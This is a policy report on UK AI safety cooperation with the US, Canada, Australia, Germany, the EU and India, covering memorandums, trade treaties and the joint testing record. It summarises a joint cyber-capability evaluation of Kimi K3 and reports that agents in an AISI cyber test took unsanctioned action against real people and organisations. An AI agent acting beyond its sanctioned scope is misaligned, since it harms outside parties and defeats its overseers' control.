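The institutes did not need the Technology Prosperity Deal in order to cooperate, because they already had a memorandum of their own. The British technology secretary and her American counterpart at the Commerce Department, Gina Raimondo, signed it on 1 April 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). It is more specific than the later deal on nearly every point. In the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary, the institutes intend to:

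- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- work together on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and contracts.

The 2025 text is firmer than the 2024 text only on staff exchanges, since it mentions exchanging people, while the 2024 text refers only to exploring the idea.

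The summary of the 2024 memorandum contains no trade condition, and the 2025 memorandum states that it is not intended to alter existing agreements between the two governments. Suspending the 2025 deal therefore did not formally change the 2024 one. The United States could still have used the trade dispute as a reason to stop the institutes' work.

The best public evidence is a joint test that the institutes carried out in July 2026, seven months into the suspension. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, CAISI (2026) published an assessment it had made with AISI of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks.

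One part of the assessment used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser, and measured how close a model came to turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest freely downloadable model on such tasks, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

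The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write or use attack code.

The institutes did this substantial piece of work quickly, and at a bad time for CAISI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that its director, Chris Fall, had just resigned, leaving it without a permanent head. Staff in both countries evidently knew each other's methods well enough to carry on.

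A Chinese model was probably the easiest choice for a joint test, though. Both governments want to know how far behind Chinese developers are, and no American company had to show an unreleased product to a foreign government. The institutes had already attempted the harder task of testing American models before their release. AISI lists two such joint evaluations, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December.

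AISI's list shows no other evaluation by the two institutes alone between December 2024 and July 2026. Twelve of those nineteen months had passed before the suspension began, so it cannot explain most of the gap. The change of US administration in January 2025 and the new administration's reorganisation of the American institute fit the dates better. If anything, joint testing increased during the suspension. CAISI had presented its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model released in November 2025, as its own work, but it assessed the model's successor with AISI.

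There is less evidence about other kinds of contact between the institutes. In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with both to test its most advanced models, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Announcing them together suggests that the company expected the institutes to keep working along similar lines, but it does not show that they exchange results. Their staff may also have met through the international network of institutes, which the United States helped to found. The network published conclusions on testing in February 2026 and met in Seoul that summer, though AISI's brief notices do not list the attendees.

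AISI's list includes no staff exchanges with CAISI, either before or during the suspension. AISI said when it announced the 2024 partnership that the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers", so the transfers have either been private or not happened. Because there is no sign of them before December 2025, their absence afterwards cannot be attributed to the trade dispute.

So the suspension did not end joint testing. The public record does not show whether it slowed the work, because neither institute publishes how often their staff talk or which findings they share in private. The pause probably did little harm to safety work, though one published test does not prove that the partnership is working well.

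The main reason is that the text linked to the trade talks added little to the 2024 memorandum. If the governments had replaced the old memorandum with the new one, the institutes would have had no other agreement to rely on when the trade talks went badly. The case therefore supports MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep technical talks in a separate channel. It is only weak evidence that linking cooperation to trade is harmless, because the testing was never really made to depend on the trade talks.

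### Access to American models

A more serious threat to AISI's work, unrelated to tariffs, came in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had reviewed them, according to Politico. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed the story on 24 September, two days after Burnham's meeting with Trump and the announcement of the defence partnership. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it.

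The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The worry was understandable, since AI agents had broken into several real computer systems that year. AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though that incident does not appear in the reports of the White House request.

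The request did not cut AISI off entirely. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1, which only a set of American organisations could use. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list all the models, and Google was not one of the two companies named in the White House request, so his example does not show that AISI had regained access to Anthropic's newest model.

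According to the Indian Express, Narayan said of the UK's position that a country which relies on another's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last. Neither memorandum would have helped him much. The 2024 text covers sharing between the institutes, subject to national law and contracts, and does not oblige an American company to show AISI anything. A separate technical channel can protect safety work from disputes over beef or taxes, but the US government can still restrict that work for security reasons.

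### Agreements with no trade condition

The UK has meanwhile made safety arrangements with countries that attach no trade condition to them. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The table compares three of these safety arrangements with the 2024 US–UK memorandum. The last column gives the number of model evaluations that AISI lists as joint work with each partner.

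| Partner and date | Safety work in the text | Joint evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2024 | Shared test methods, at least one joint test, research, information sharing, possible staff exchanges | Three |
| Canada, May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Common security standards, information sharing through intelligence channels, regular talks on capabilities and test methods, possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | None |
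| Australia, May 2026 | Information sharing, joint research on measuring and managing risks, best practice in testing, possible staff exchanges | None |
| Germany, June 2026 | Best practice in evaluation, aligned research priorities, exchanges of expertise | None |

The Canadian arrangement is the most detailed of the three. The 2024 version provided for secondments and shared computing power, and AISI was to share part of its priority access to a national research computer with its Canadian counterpart for joint work, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. The renewed text, published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, adds a route for sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. No other arrangement in the table specifies a channel for such reports. The two governments also want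 interoperable standards, so that each can recognise the other's sound security practices. Meltzer and others hope to achieve something similar through trade agreements.

Australia is a useful comparison because its trade agreement with the UK already contains an AI provision, yet the two governments signed a separate memorandum when they wanted their institutes to work together. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) says they will share what they learn about new capabilities, do joint research and support the international network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the memorandum will also "open the door to staff exchanges". The soft clause in the trade agreement may have helped to create goodwill, but neither government mentions it when describing the memorandum.

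The German text is the vaguest, with no promise of a joint test or a staff exchange. However, the work is part of a science partnership under the friendship treaty that the two countries signed in 2025. A treaty can therefore give safety work a formal basis without tying it to tariffs. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* includes a reminder from the German minister, Karsten Wildberger, that the cooperation must respect the powers of the EU AI Office, so Germany cannot offer the UK everything that an independent regulator could.

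None of the three partnerships has yet published a joint evaluation of a model. It is too early to expect one from Australia or Germany. The Australian institute was still being set up when the governments signed, and Germany was only planning its own, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Canada has had more time, and its partnership has supported research even without a joint test. The Canadian institute has joined AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control and had raised £27 million by February 2026.

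The American partnership has produced the most, but the trade condition can hardly be the reason, since all the joint tests were done under the older memorandum, which has no such condition. The United States has an experienced testing body and most of the leading developers, advantages that the wording of an agreement could not give Australia or Germany.

The other partnerships also depend partly on the US government. Kendall said foreign interest in AISI had grown after it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. What AISI can teach its partners comes largely from testing American systems. If the US government kept the newest models from AISI for long, the institute would have less to share with Australia, Germany and Canada, regardless of their agreements with the UK.

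Burnham now hopes to unite the G20 countries around common AI standards in a wider "pact" at their Manchester summit in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a December 2026 Politico article. Few people know what form the pact would take, and he would need the agreement of both the United States and China. He was expected to begin with private talks and to avoid any major announcement when he took over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December 2026.

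## The UK and the EU, which cooperate without a common AI law

The EU has a general AI law and the UK has none, but the UK has closer treaty ties with the EU than with any other partner. The two sides have used those ties for food, carbon markets and student exchanges, but very little for AI safety. On 20 November 2026 their leaders announced a Digital Partnership that could increase cooperation on AI safety, though they have not yet agreed what it will contain.

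### What existed before the November summit

The digital trade rules in the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) date from 2020 and do not mention AI. The closest provision is Article 211, under which the parties exchange information on regulatory matters in digital trade, including "emerging technologies". British officials can use it to ask about the AI Act, but neither side has to change its rules in response. The source code article in the same part of the treaty is firmer and limits regulators. Niestadt also lists each side's right to regulate, commitments on data flows and a regular cyber dialogue, which the two sides have held every December since 2023.

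The summit of May 2025 added little. According to Niestadt, the leaders did not explicitly mention digital policy in their joint statement. techUK reported at the time that they agreed, in a separate security and defence partnership, to exchange views on new technologies, including international efforts to govern the responsible use of AI in security.

The most concrete cooperation is on computing. The UK joined the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, in January 2024 and its supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, later that year. It is also taking part in the EU's "AI factories", centres that offer supercomputer time and technical help. It plans to host an "antenna" at the University of Edinburgh, which would give local users remote access to a factory elsewhere in Europe. The factories mainly serve researchers, start-ups and smaller companies, so this cooperation supports building AI in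 Britain more than testing it.

The UK and the EU have also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention would be hard to use as a basis for joint testing, because it leaves out national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies.

### What the leaders agreed in November 2026

The official text, the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), has 72 paragraphs. The leaders had finished some of the work it describes and had only started the rest.

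| Subject | Position on 20 November 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Food and plant products | Negotiations concluded | Applies from 1 March 2028 |
| Linked carbon markets | Negotiations concluded | Both sides aim to apply it from 2028 |
| Youth Experience Scheme | Agreed in principle | Applies by 2028, with places open by January 2030 |
| University tuition fees | Not agreed | Talks to end within six months |
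| Digital Partnership (paragraph 54) | Intention to launch it, with a list of possible subjects | Launch in early 2027 |
| Economic security dialogue (paragraphs 70 and 71) | Commitment to set it up | Progress reviews every four months |

The dates for the first three come from The Brussels Times. According to Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet as digital partnership takes shape* (2026), the leaders wrote about the Digital Partnership only in paragraph 54. They listed "artificial intelligence, including AI security and safety" alongside secure connectivity, quantum technology, digital wallets, trust services (such as electronic signatures) and online safety as areas it "could cover", so the officials who draft the partnership could leave AI safety out without breaking a promise. The British government also does not seem to have treated the partnership as a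 main result. The Cabinet Office's official collection of documents, *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026), has separate explainers on food, carbon and the youth scheme, but none on the partnership.

The two sides commit in paragraph 70 to an economic security dialogue that would cover export controls, leaks of sensitive technology and supply chains. Under paragraph 71, if they agree to cooperate on a particular supply chain, the UK "would ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures". techUK reports that emerging technologies are on the list of possible chains. It summarises the paragraph as a British agreement to follow EU outcomes, which is slightly too strong because the UK has to agree to each chain first. If it agreed to cooperate on AI chips, it would have to match what the EU did about them.

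The leaders also recorded that they had finished the TCA review required by Article 776 and had found that the agreement "functions effectively", apart from certain barriers. This finding gives little reason to expect an AI clause in the treaty soon, which makes the partnership more important.

The EU's existing Digital Partnerships suggest what to expect. Biometric Update lists partnerships with Japan and South Korea (2022), Singapore and Canada (2023) and Brazil (2026). They are political arrangements without dispute settlement, and ministers oversee them. They can start slowly. The Canadian partnership dates from November 2023, but its ministerial council did not meet until 8 December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Singapore is a more encouraging example. In November 2024 it signed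 an arrangement on AI safety with the EU AI Office that provides for joint testing, although, like the UK, it has no general AI law.

### Whether the partnership depends on tuition fees

The EU wants its students to pay the same fees at British universities as British students. The UK has offered only "significantly reduced" fees, and the leaders gave themselves six months to settle the matter, according to Reuters' *Britain, EU clinch food and youth deals*. That puts the deadline at 20 May 2027.

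Accounts differ on what happens if the two sides fail to agree on tuition fees. The Greek news site ot.gr, relaying the German agency DPA, reported that the summit agreements would take effect only if there was also a deal on fees. Freedom Bunker's *UK’s Burnham Declares EU Deal ‘Done’* (2026), a partisan account that draws on the Daily Mail, reports a similar warning from EU officials and a denial from Downing Street. It also reports that in the final text the two sides say they want the food, carbon and youth agreements to enter into force together. The Dispute Index's *Burnham's UK-EU summit deals, their critics and the tuition fee row* (2026) also describes the two sides as disagreeing on the question. Even without a written condition, the EU can hold the package back by delaying its own approval.

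The Digital Partnership appears to be outside this dispute. None of these accounts lists it among the linked agreements. The leaders intend to launch it in early 2027, probably before the deadline on fees. As a political arrangement, it also needs no ratification that the EU could withhold.

But the EU could delay it informally, as it did with Horizon Europe. When the UK and the EU concluded the TCA in December 2020, they agreed in principle that the UK would join the research programme. The EU then held back for more than two years because of a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. British researchers had no part in the dispute, but they could not take up EU grants on normal terms until the governments settled it. If the talks on fees go badly, the EU could also delay a partnership that does not yet exist. AISI and the AI Office would be less exposed to such a delay if they signed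 their own arrangement first.

### How mutual recognition works

Trade negotiators usually connect two different sets of rules through mutual recognition. The basic version covers tests and certificates and leaves each side's rules unchanged. Suppose a company in Leeds makes lifts whose doors use AI to avoid closing on passengers, and wants to sell one to a hospital in Lyon. If the UK and the EU had a mutual recognition agreement that covered lifts, the process would be roughly as follows.

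1. The agreement lists the British and EU laws that apply to lifts.
2. The British government nominates a testing body in the UK that knows the EU's rules.
3. The EU checks the nomination and may object. If it accepts, a joint committee adds the body to a list.
4. The British body tests the lift against the EU's requirements, including those of the AI Act.
5. It issues a certificate, and the company sells the lift in Lyon without paying for a second assessment in the EU.
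6. French inspectors can still act if the lift proves dangerous, and the EU can ask for the body's removal from the list if its work is poor.

The company in Leeds has to meet EU rules in full, and saves only the cost and delay of having somebody in the EU confirm that it does. A more ambitious version, often called equivalence, would let the company sell a lift in France that met only British rules. The EU would first have to find that British law gave the same protection, which is difficult in the case of AI because the UK has no comparable law.

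Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a testing body in a non-EU country to do the work of an EU one if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The requirements cover independence, technical competence and confidentiality.

The UK and the EU have no agreement to recognise each other's product testing. British negotiators asked for one in 2020, but the EU refused, partly because it did not want Britain to become a testing centre for the single market from outside. British bodies therefore lost the right to certify products for the EU when the UK left the single market at the end of that year. The TCA includes some narrower arrangements, such as one under which the two sides accept each other's inspections of medicine factories.

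### Why it does not reach frontier models

Even with an agreement, Article 39 would cover only a small part of AI. Most developers of stand-alone systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance without an outside certificate. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as lifts, that already needed it under older laws. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

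Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, which does not use certificates. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must tell the Commission about the model, test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office supervises the developer directly on the Commission's behalf. Because no testing body stands between the developer and the regulator, a British body has no role to take over, and the EU has no certificate to offer in exchange.

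British test results could still be useful as evidence. The EU's code of practice for these models, which developers can follow to show compliance, asks them in many cases to bring in independent outside evaluators. A developer might offer AISI's findings, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give them. Thurnherr and colleagues list a similar idea, the mutual recognition of evaluation results, as a form of collaboration. Using British results in this way would require a shared view of what makes a test good, but not a trade agreement.

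Confidentiality is the harder legal problem. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. The Digital Partnership could include such an arrangement. But AISI is not a regulator, so the Commission might doubt that Article 78 lets it send AISI a developer's secrets. The UK could name a regulator as the recipient, or Parliament could give AISI some regulatory status, though that might make developers less willing to show AISI unreleased models.

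### What AISI and the AI Office could do together

Thurnherr and colleagues favour joint tests of models that are already on the market, because these involve few secrets. For tests that need special access or sensitive information, such as pre-release tests on national security threats, they recommend that each body work alone, since every extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. This would exclude much of AISI's most valuable work from joint testing, but the limit seems realistic. The two bodies could still agree on who tests which models and measure results in the same way, so that each can use what the other publishes.

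The brief also proposes a division of labour. AISI would lead on new test methods and the most dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. The AI Office would concentrate on turning established methods into standard procedures for regulators. The brief suggests starting with a memorandum between the two bodies, and also suggests jointly funded researchers who would rotate between their offices. The bodies could begin by sharing the incident reports each receives, with a guide to explain differences in definitions, and might later build a common register.

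When the brief came out in March 2025, AISI and the AI Office were badly matched. AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not carried out a technical evaluation and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The AI Office has since gained its enforcement powers, which give it a stronger reason to want AISI's expertise.

The UK and the EU are known to have cooperated mostly in larger groups. Both contributed to the International AI Safety Report and joined the international network of institutes, which AISI now chairs, according to City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*. Niestadt adds that they have worked on shared approaches to measuring advanced capabilities. In 2025 the network published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, in which the UK and the European Commission took part.

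The two bodies do not appear to have announced a memorandum with each other, a staff exchange or a joint evaluation involving only them. Their staff may talk often in private, but the lack of anything like AISI's arrangements with the US, Canada, Australia and Germany is noticeable. A memorandum would be the simplest way for the Digital Partnership to add something on AI safety.

### The fear of taking rules without a vote

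Many British ministers and companies worry that closer cooperation will lead to EU rules in the UK. City AM reported in May 2026 that ministers in the technology department had resisted proposals for closer alignment with the AI Act. One person briefed on the discussions had told the Financial Times that AI regulation was "the biggest concern by far", because the UK's lighter approach had helped attract investment. Another official feared that the UK would lose its "freedom to flex" between Brussels and Washington, which has its own objections to EU digital rules.

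The food agreement shows what they have in mind. The UK will have to follow EU food and plant safety rules, including later changes to them. The outline the two sides agreed in May 2025 allowed the UK to contribute while the EU prepares a rule, but gave it no vote. It also made the EU's Court of Justice the final authority on EU law in any dispute. The UK accepted this because exporters would no longer need most certificates and checks. An AI agreement on the same terms would offer the UK much less in return, since software doesn't go through border checks and a British developer that sells in the EU must follow the AI Act anyway.

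The fear is a reasonable objection to adopting the AI Act, but it has little to do with shared testing. AISI and the AI Office could run the same test on the same model, and the UK could then do nothing about the result while the EU fined the developer. The leaders also wrote, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, that they would cooperate on science and technology while "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". Three days after the summit, a Conservative MP asked whether the partnership would bring Britain into the EU's digital identity system, and Burnham said it would not. Ministers would probably face the same question about the AI Act if they announced joint testing.

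Northern Ireland is a partial exception. Under the Windsor Framework, part of the Brexit settlement, many EU rules on goods still apply there, to avoid checks on the Irish border. According to the UK government's account of a February 2026 meeting, the UK and the EU were still discussing what the AI Act meant for the Framework and had agreed to work towards a conclusion "at pace". If they decide to apply parts of the Act, a lift whose doors use AI might have to meet them in Belfast but not in Leeds. Because the Framework concerns goods, frontier models used online should be largely unaffected.

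### Industry's worry about European cloud rules

Technology companies in Britain are more worried about losing European customers. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would tighten the conditions under which European public bodies buy cloud and AI services, to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers. The industry association techUK estimates that British firms could miss out on about £20 billion in public contracts, according to ITPro. It also claims that the law could wipe out nearly half of the UK's projected economic growth over five years, and warns that a draft report in the European Parliament would widen the law's scope.

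The second figure is hard to believe. The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year. If it grew by 1.5 per cent annually, its yearly output would be about £230 billion higher after five years, and half of that is over £100 billion. Losing contracts worth £20 billion would have to do extraordinary indirect damage to cost that much. techUK represents companies that want those contracts, so the lower figure is the safer guide, but it is still an industry estimate for a law that the EU has not yet passed.

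techUK calls the proposal "an immediate test" of the summit's commitment to openness, and says the hopes for security and cyber cooperation will fail if the EU shuts British suppliers out. It is probably right that a bitter dispute over contracts would sour the talks on the Digital Partnership. But AISI does not sell cloud services, and a law on what European public bodies may buy would not stop the AI Office from comparing test results with it.

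## India and France, and what a trade treaty adds to a declaration

India signs its own trade treaties, and its agreement with the UK has articles that cover AI. France leaves trade negotiations to the EU, so by itself it can offer the UK only summit declarations and arrangements between research bodies. The UK does little AI safety work with either country, but it does less with India, which suggests that treaties are not the better way to arrange such work.

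India and France differ in other ways that may explain more about their AI safety cooperation with the UK than the choice between a treaty and a declaration does. France already shares digital trade rules with the UK through the EU, and will share them with India once the EU–India agreement takes effect. France also has a leading AI developer, Mistral, and, unlike India, helped to found the international network of safety institutes.

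### The AI articles in the UK–India agreement

The *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* between the UK and India has been in force since July 2026. According to the WTO's *United Kingdom - India* database entry, the implementation period runs to 2040, so both governments expect to work under the agreement for a long time.

The *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* lists AI as one of seven examples of an "emerging technology", along with quantum technologies, digital twins and the Internet of Things. Article 12.17 covers them together, and no article is about AI alone. The two governments "shall endeavour" to develop frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of emerging technologies, and to cooperate on them where digital trade is concerned. This cooperation could include exchanging information on laws and enforcement, or working on unintended bias, technical standards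 and algorithmic transparency.

This is close to DEPA's AI article, but slightly more demanding, because the UK and India promise to try to develop frameworks, while DEPA's members promise to try to promote them. The UK–India text is weaker on international principles, because the two governments only "recognise the importance" of taking these into account, whereas DEPA's members must try to do so. The UK and India also don't name the OECD principles, although the UK did in some of its other agreements.

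The word "safe" applies only to the use of a technology. A government could therefore satisfy the article with a full set of rules on how banks and hospitals use AI and none on how a developer trains a frontier model. Because the promise covers emerging technologies in general, work on connected household devices would also count towards it.

India accepted firmer language elsewhere in the chapter. Mukherjee (2025), in *India-UK CETA*, points out that India's earlier digital trade chapter with the United Arab Emirates relied on phrases such as "shall endeavour", whereas in the British agreement India took on firm duties, such as maintaining a legal framework for electronic transactions. The soft wording on AI was therefore a choice, though perhaps not India's alone, since the UK has also accepted soft AI clauses with countries that regulate much as it does.

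Some of the most useful provisions for AI safety are outside Article 12.17 and don't mention AI.

| Provision | How firm it is | What it could do for AI safety | Can a panel rule on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12.16, cybersecurity | The parties try to cooperate | Warnings about malicious code and intrusions, including those that involve AI | Yes |
| Article 12.17, emerging technologies | The parties try to develop frameworks and to cooperate | Exchange of experience on AI rules and standards | Yes |
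| Article 12.19, cooperation | The parties "shall exchange information" | Regular exchange on laws and policies that concern digital trade | Yes |
| Chapter 14, innovation | A working group must meet, but chooses its own subjects | Work on risk management and on trials of technology across borders | No |
| Article 25.5, provision of information | Each party must answer the other's questions about a measure that may affect the agreement | Questions about a new AI law | Yes |

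Article 25.5 is the strongest of these. If the UK passed a law on frontier models and India thought it might affect trade under the agreement, the UK would have to answer India's questions within a reasonable time. India would have the same duty towards the UK. The duty covers what governments do, so neither could use it to find out what a company's tests had shown. The agreement's general provisions also let a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm a particular company's legitimate commercial interests.

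### What a dispute over the AI article would look like

The parties excluded some chapters from dispute settlement, such as the one on good regulatory practice, but not the digital trade chapter. If the UK complained that India had failed to develop any framework for safe AI, India would have 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin consultations. If the consultations had not settled the matter after 60 days, the UK could ask for a panel of three arbitrators.

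The UK would almost certainly lose, because India could present the panel with the AI governance guidelines it published in November 2025 as its framework. The guidelines include safety among their principles and propose a national database of AI incidents. If India brought the same complaint, the UK could cite the principles it gave its regulators in 2023. Both governments had done roughly what the article requires before it took effect, so neither has to do anything new to comply.

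The chapter's scope would be a further problem. It applies only to government measures that affect trade by electronic means, and a failure to supervise the internal testing of an unreleased model might not count as such a measure.

### The Innovation Working Group

Chapter 14 sets up an Innovation Working Group of officials from both governments, which has a better chance of being useful. The group may discuss AI, best practice in risk management and "experimental testing of technologies across borders", which is the nearest the agreement comes to joint testing. That phrase appears under regulatory approaches that help innovation, and the negotiators probably had in mind companies trying out a new product in both countries. But officials could reasonably read it to cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

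The UK Department for Business and Trade's *UK-India CETA Chapter 14* (2025) lists future regulatory approaches, commercialisation and supply chains as likely subjects for the group, but does not mention safety.

In techUK's *UK India free trade agreement*, the association complains that the chapter has no binding commitments or structured mechanisms. That is only half right. The chapter is outside dispute settlement, and the group can act only by mutual agreement. But the structure is fairly detailed:

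- each government names a contact point within 30 days of the agreement's entry into force;
- the group meets at least once a year for the first three years;
- it adopts a work plan and normally publishes an agreed summary of each meeting;
- it may set up joint activities and consult outside experts;
- it reports within five years of its first meeting to the Joint Committee, which oversees the whole agreement.

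According to the Indian Ministry of Commerce and Industry, senior officials sit on the Joint Committee. A proposal from the working group would therefore reach people with the authority to act on it. Unlike the deadlines in the US–UK technology deal, the treaty's deadlines are already running. They started in July 2026, and the first meeting is due by July 2027.

The two governments must review the agreement's digital trade chapter by July 2031, and they could add something on frontier AI then. A separate article obliges India to hold talks with the UK, if asked, when it agrees to rules on personal data protection, data flows or data storage with another trading partner. The Department for Business and Trade presents this as a chance to negotiate on data flows later. The article covers only those three subjects, so if India agreed to a strong AI safety clause with Japan, for example, the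 UK would have no right to talks about a similar one.

### What the UK and India do outside the treaty

The UK and India had been cooperating on AI before they signed the trade agreement. They launched the Technology Security Initiative in July 2024, with their national security advisers in charge. It covers telecoms, semiconductors, critical minerals, quantum technology, biotechnology, advanced materials and AI. It has no legal force and did not set up a joint programme to test models.

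The main AI project to follow is a joint centre, which Starmer and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, announced in Mumbai in October 2025. It is meant to advance "responsible and trustworthy" AI in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. This research can make AI more reliable in a hospital or a bank, but it has little to do with whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

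Neither the treaty, which contains the word "safe", nor the political arrangements, which tend to use "responsible" and "trustworthy", gives AISI a role. India announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025, as a network that draws on universities and other research bodies. The Indian institute is a possible partner for AISI, though it is organised more around research projects than tests of new models. The two institutes do not appear to have signed a bilateral arrangement like those AISI has with its Canadian and Australian counterparts.

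One advantage of the Technology Security Initiative is that national security advisers run it. They can deal with classified warnings about a model, whereas a trade committee would be a strange place to discuss a biological weapons risk. If the UK wanted to tell India about a serious finding, it would probably use the security channel rather than the trade agreement.

### The EU and India

The EU and India similarly divide their cooperation between a trade treaty and a political forum, and in their case the forum has clearly gone further on AI.

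The India–EU trade agreement, concluded in January 2026, has twenty chapters. The European Commission lists one on digital trade and one on good regulatory practices, but none on innovation or technology. CSEP's *India–EU Free Trade Agreement*, an analysis from an Indian think tank, says the digital chapter is notable mainly for what it avoids. Both sides remain free to decide how far to protect personal data, and they postponed the question of data flows to a review after five years. CSEP's account of the chapter also covers source code, electronic contracts and invoices, paperless trade, consumer protection and spam, but does not mention AI safety.

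The delay on data flows matters much more to companies that want to process Indian customers' data in Europe than to AI safety. A testing body in Delhi could send the AI Office a description of a dangerous capability without moving any personal data, and no trade rule would prevent it.

CSEP also finds that the two sides excluded competition, subsidies, small businesses and sustainable food from dispute settlement. It sees a two-tier agreement, in which tariff promises are binding and many regulatory ones rely on dialogue. An AI safety clause would very likely have ended up in the second tier.

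The negotiators did show that a trade agreement can deal with a specific regulation. India was worried about the EU's carbon border charge, a levy on certain imports based on the emissions from making them, and the agreement has an annex on it. The EU promises technical help and treatment no worse than it gives other non-EU countries. CSEP points out that India got talks but no exemption. Even so, a similar annex on the AI Act would have been possible. It could, for instance, have set out how Indian testing bodies might qualify to assess products for the European market. India seems to have cared more about steel and aluminium, understandably, since it sells a lot of both to Europe.

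The political forum is the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, which ministers launched in 2023. At its second meeting, in New Delhi in February 2025, they agreed that the EU AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, would deepen their cooperation. This would include exchanging information on open research questions about trustworthy AI, working together on large language models and developing tools for ethical AI. The ministers did not promise a joint test or set any dates, but they named the organisations that would do the work, unlike the UK and India in their trade agreement.

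### The United States and India

India's AI arrangements with the United States show how easily a government can drop safety language that is not backed by a treaty. In January 2023 the two countries began an initiative on critical and emerging technology, partly to develop common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. This was a modest version of the third task, aligning standards.

In February 2025 Trump and Modi announced a replacement called TRUST. Its AI plans were mostly about infrastructure. The governments would draw up a roadmap for building American AI data centres in India, help India to obtain processors, protect the technology and reduce regulatory barriers. Common benchmarks were no longer a prominent aim. The governments could make this change without breaking or amending an agreement, because the earlier initiative was only a political understanding.

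Trade relations then deteriorated. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. In February 2026 the two governments published a framework for an interim trade agreement, with a tariff of 18 per cent. They said they would trade more graphics processors and other data centre equipment, remove "burdensome" practices in digital trade, and negotiate digital rules as part of a later, fuller agreement. Later that month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for chips and AI.

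None of this commits either side to test a model or report an incident. The trade talks could make AI regulation harder in India, depending on which practices the United States considers burdensome.

### Why India guards its freedom to regulate

Indian ministers and officials have given several reasons for avoiding firm international rules on digital matters.

- *Its laws are unfinished.* Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, told G20 trade ministers in 2020 that developing countries needed room to make policy because many had yet to complete their laws on data and digital trade. India passed a data protection law in 2023 but issued the detailed rules only in November 2025, and companies have until 2027 to meet most of them. It was therefore still putting its own system in place while it negotiated with the UK and the EU.
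- *Data is a resource for development.* Goyal also said that countries should have fair access to data. India fears that a rule on free data flows would let foreign companies profit from Indian data while local competitors fell behind.
- *Rules on AI should not come too early.* The guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint". They advise against a separate AI law for now, on the grounds that existing laws can deal with many of the risks.

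India has also stayed out of the e-commerce negotiations among a group of WTO members, arguing that the whole membership should decide on such rules.

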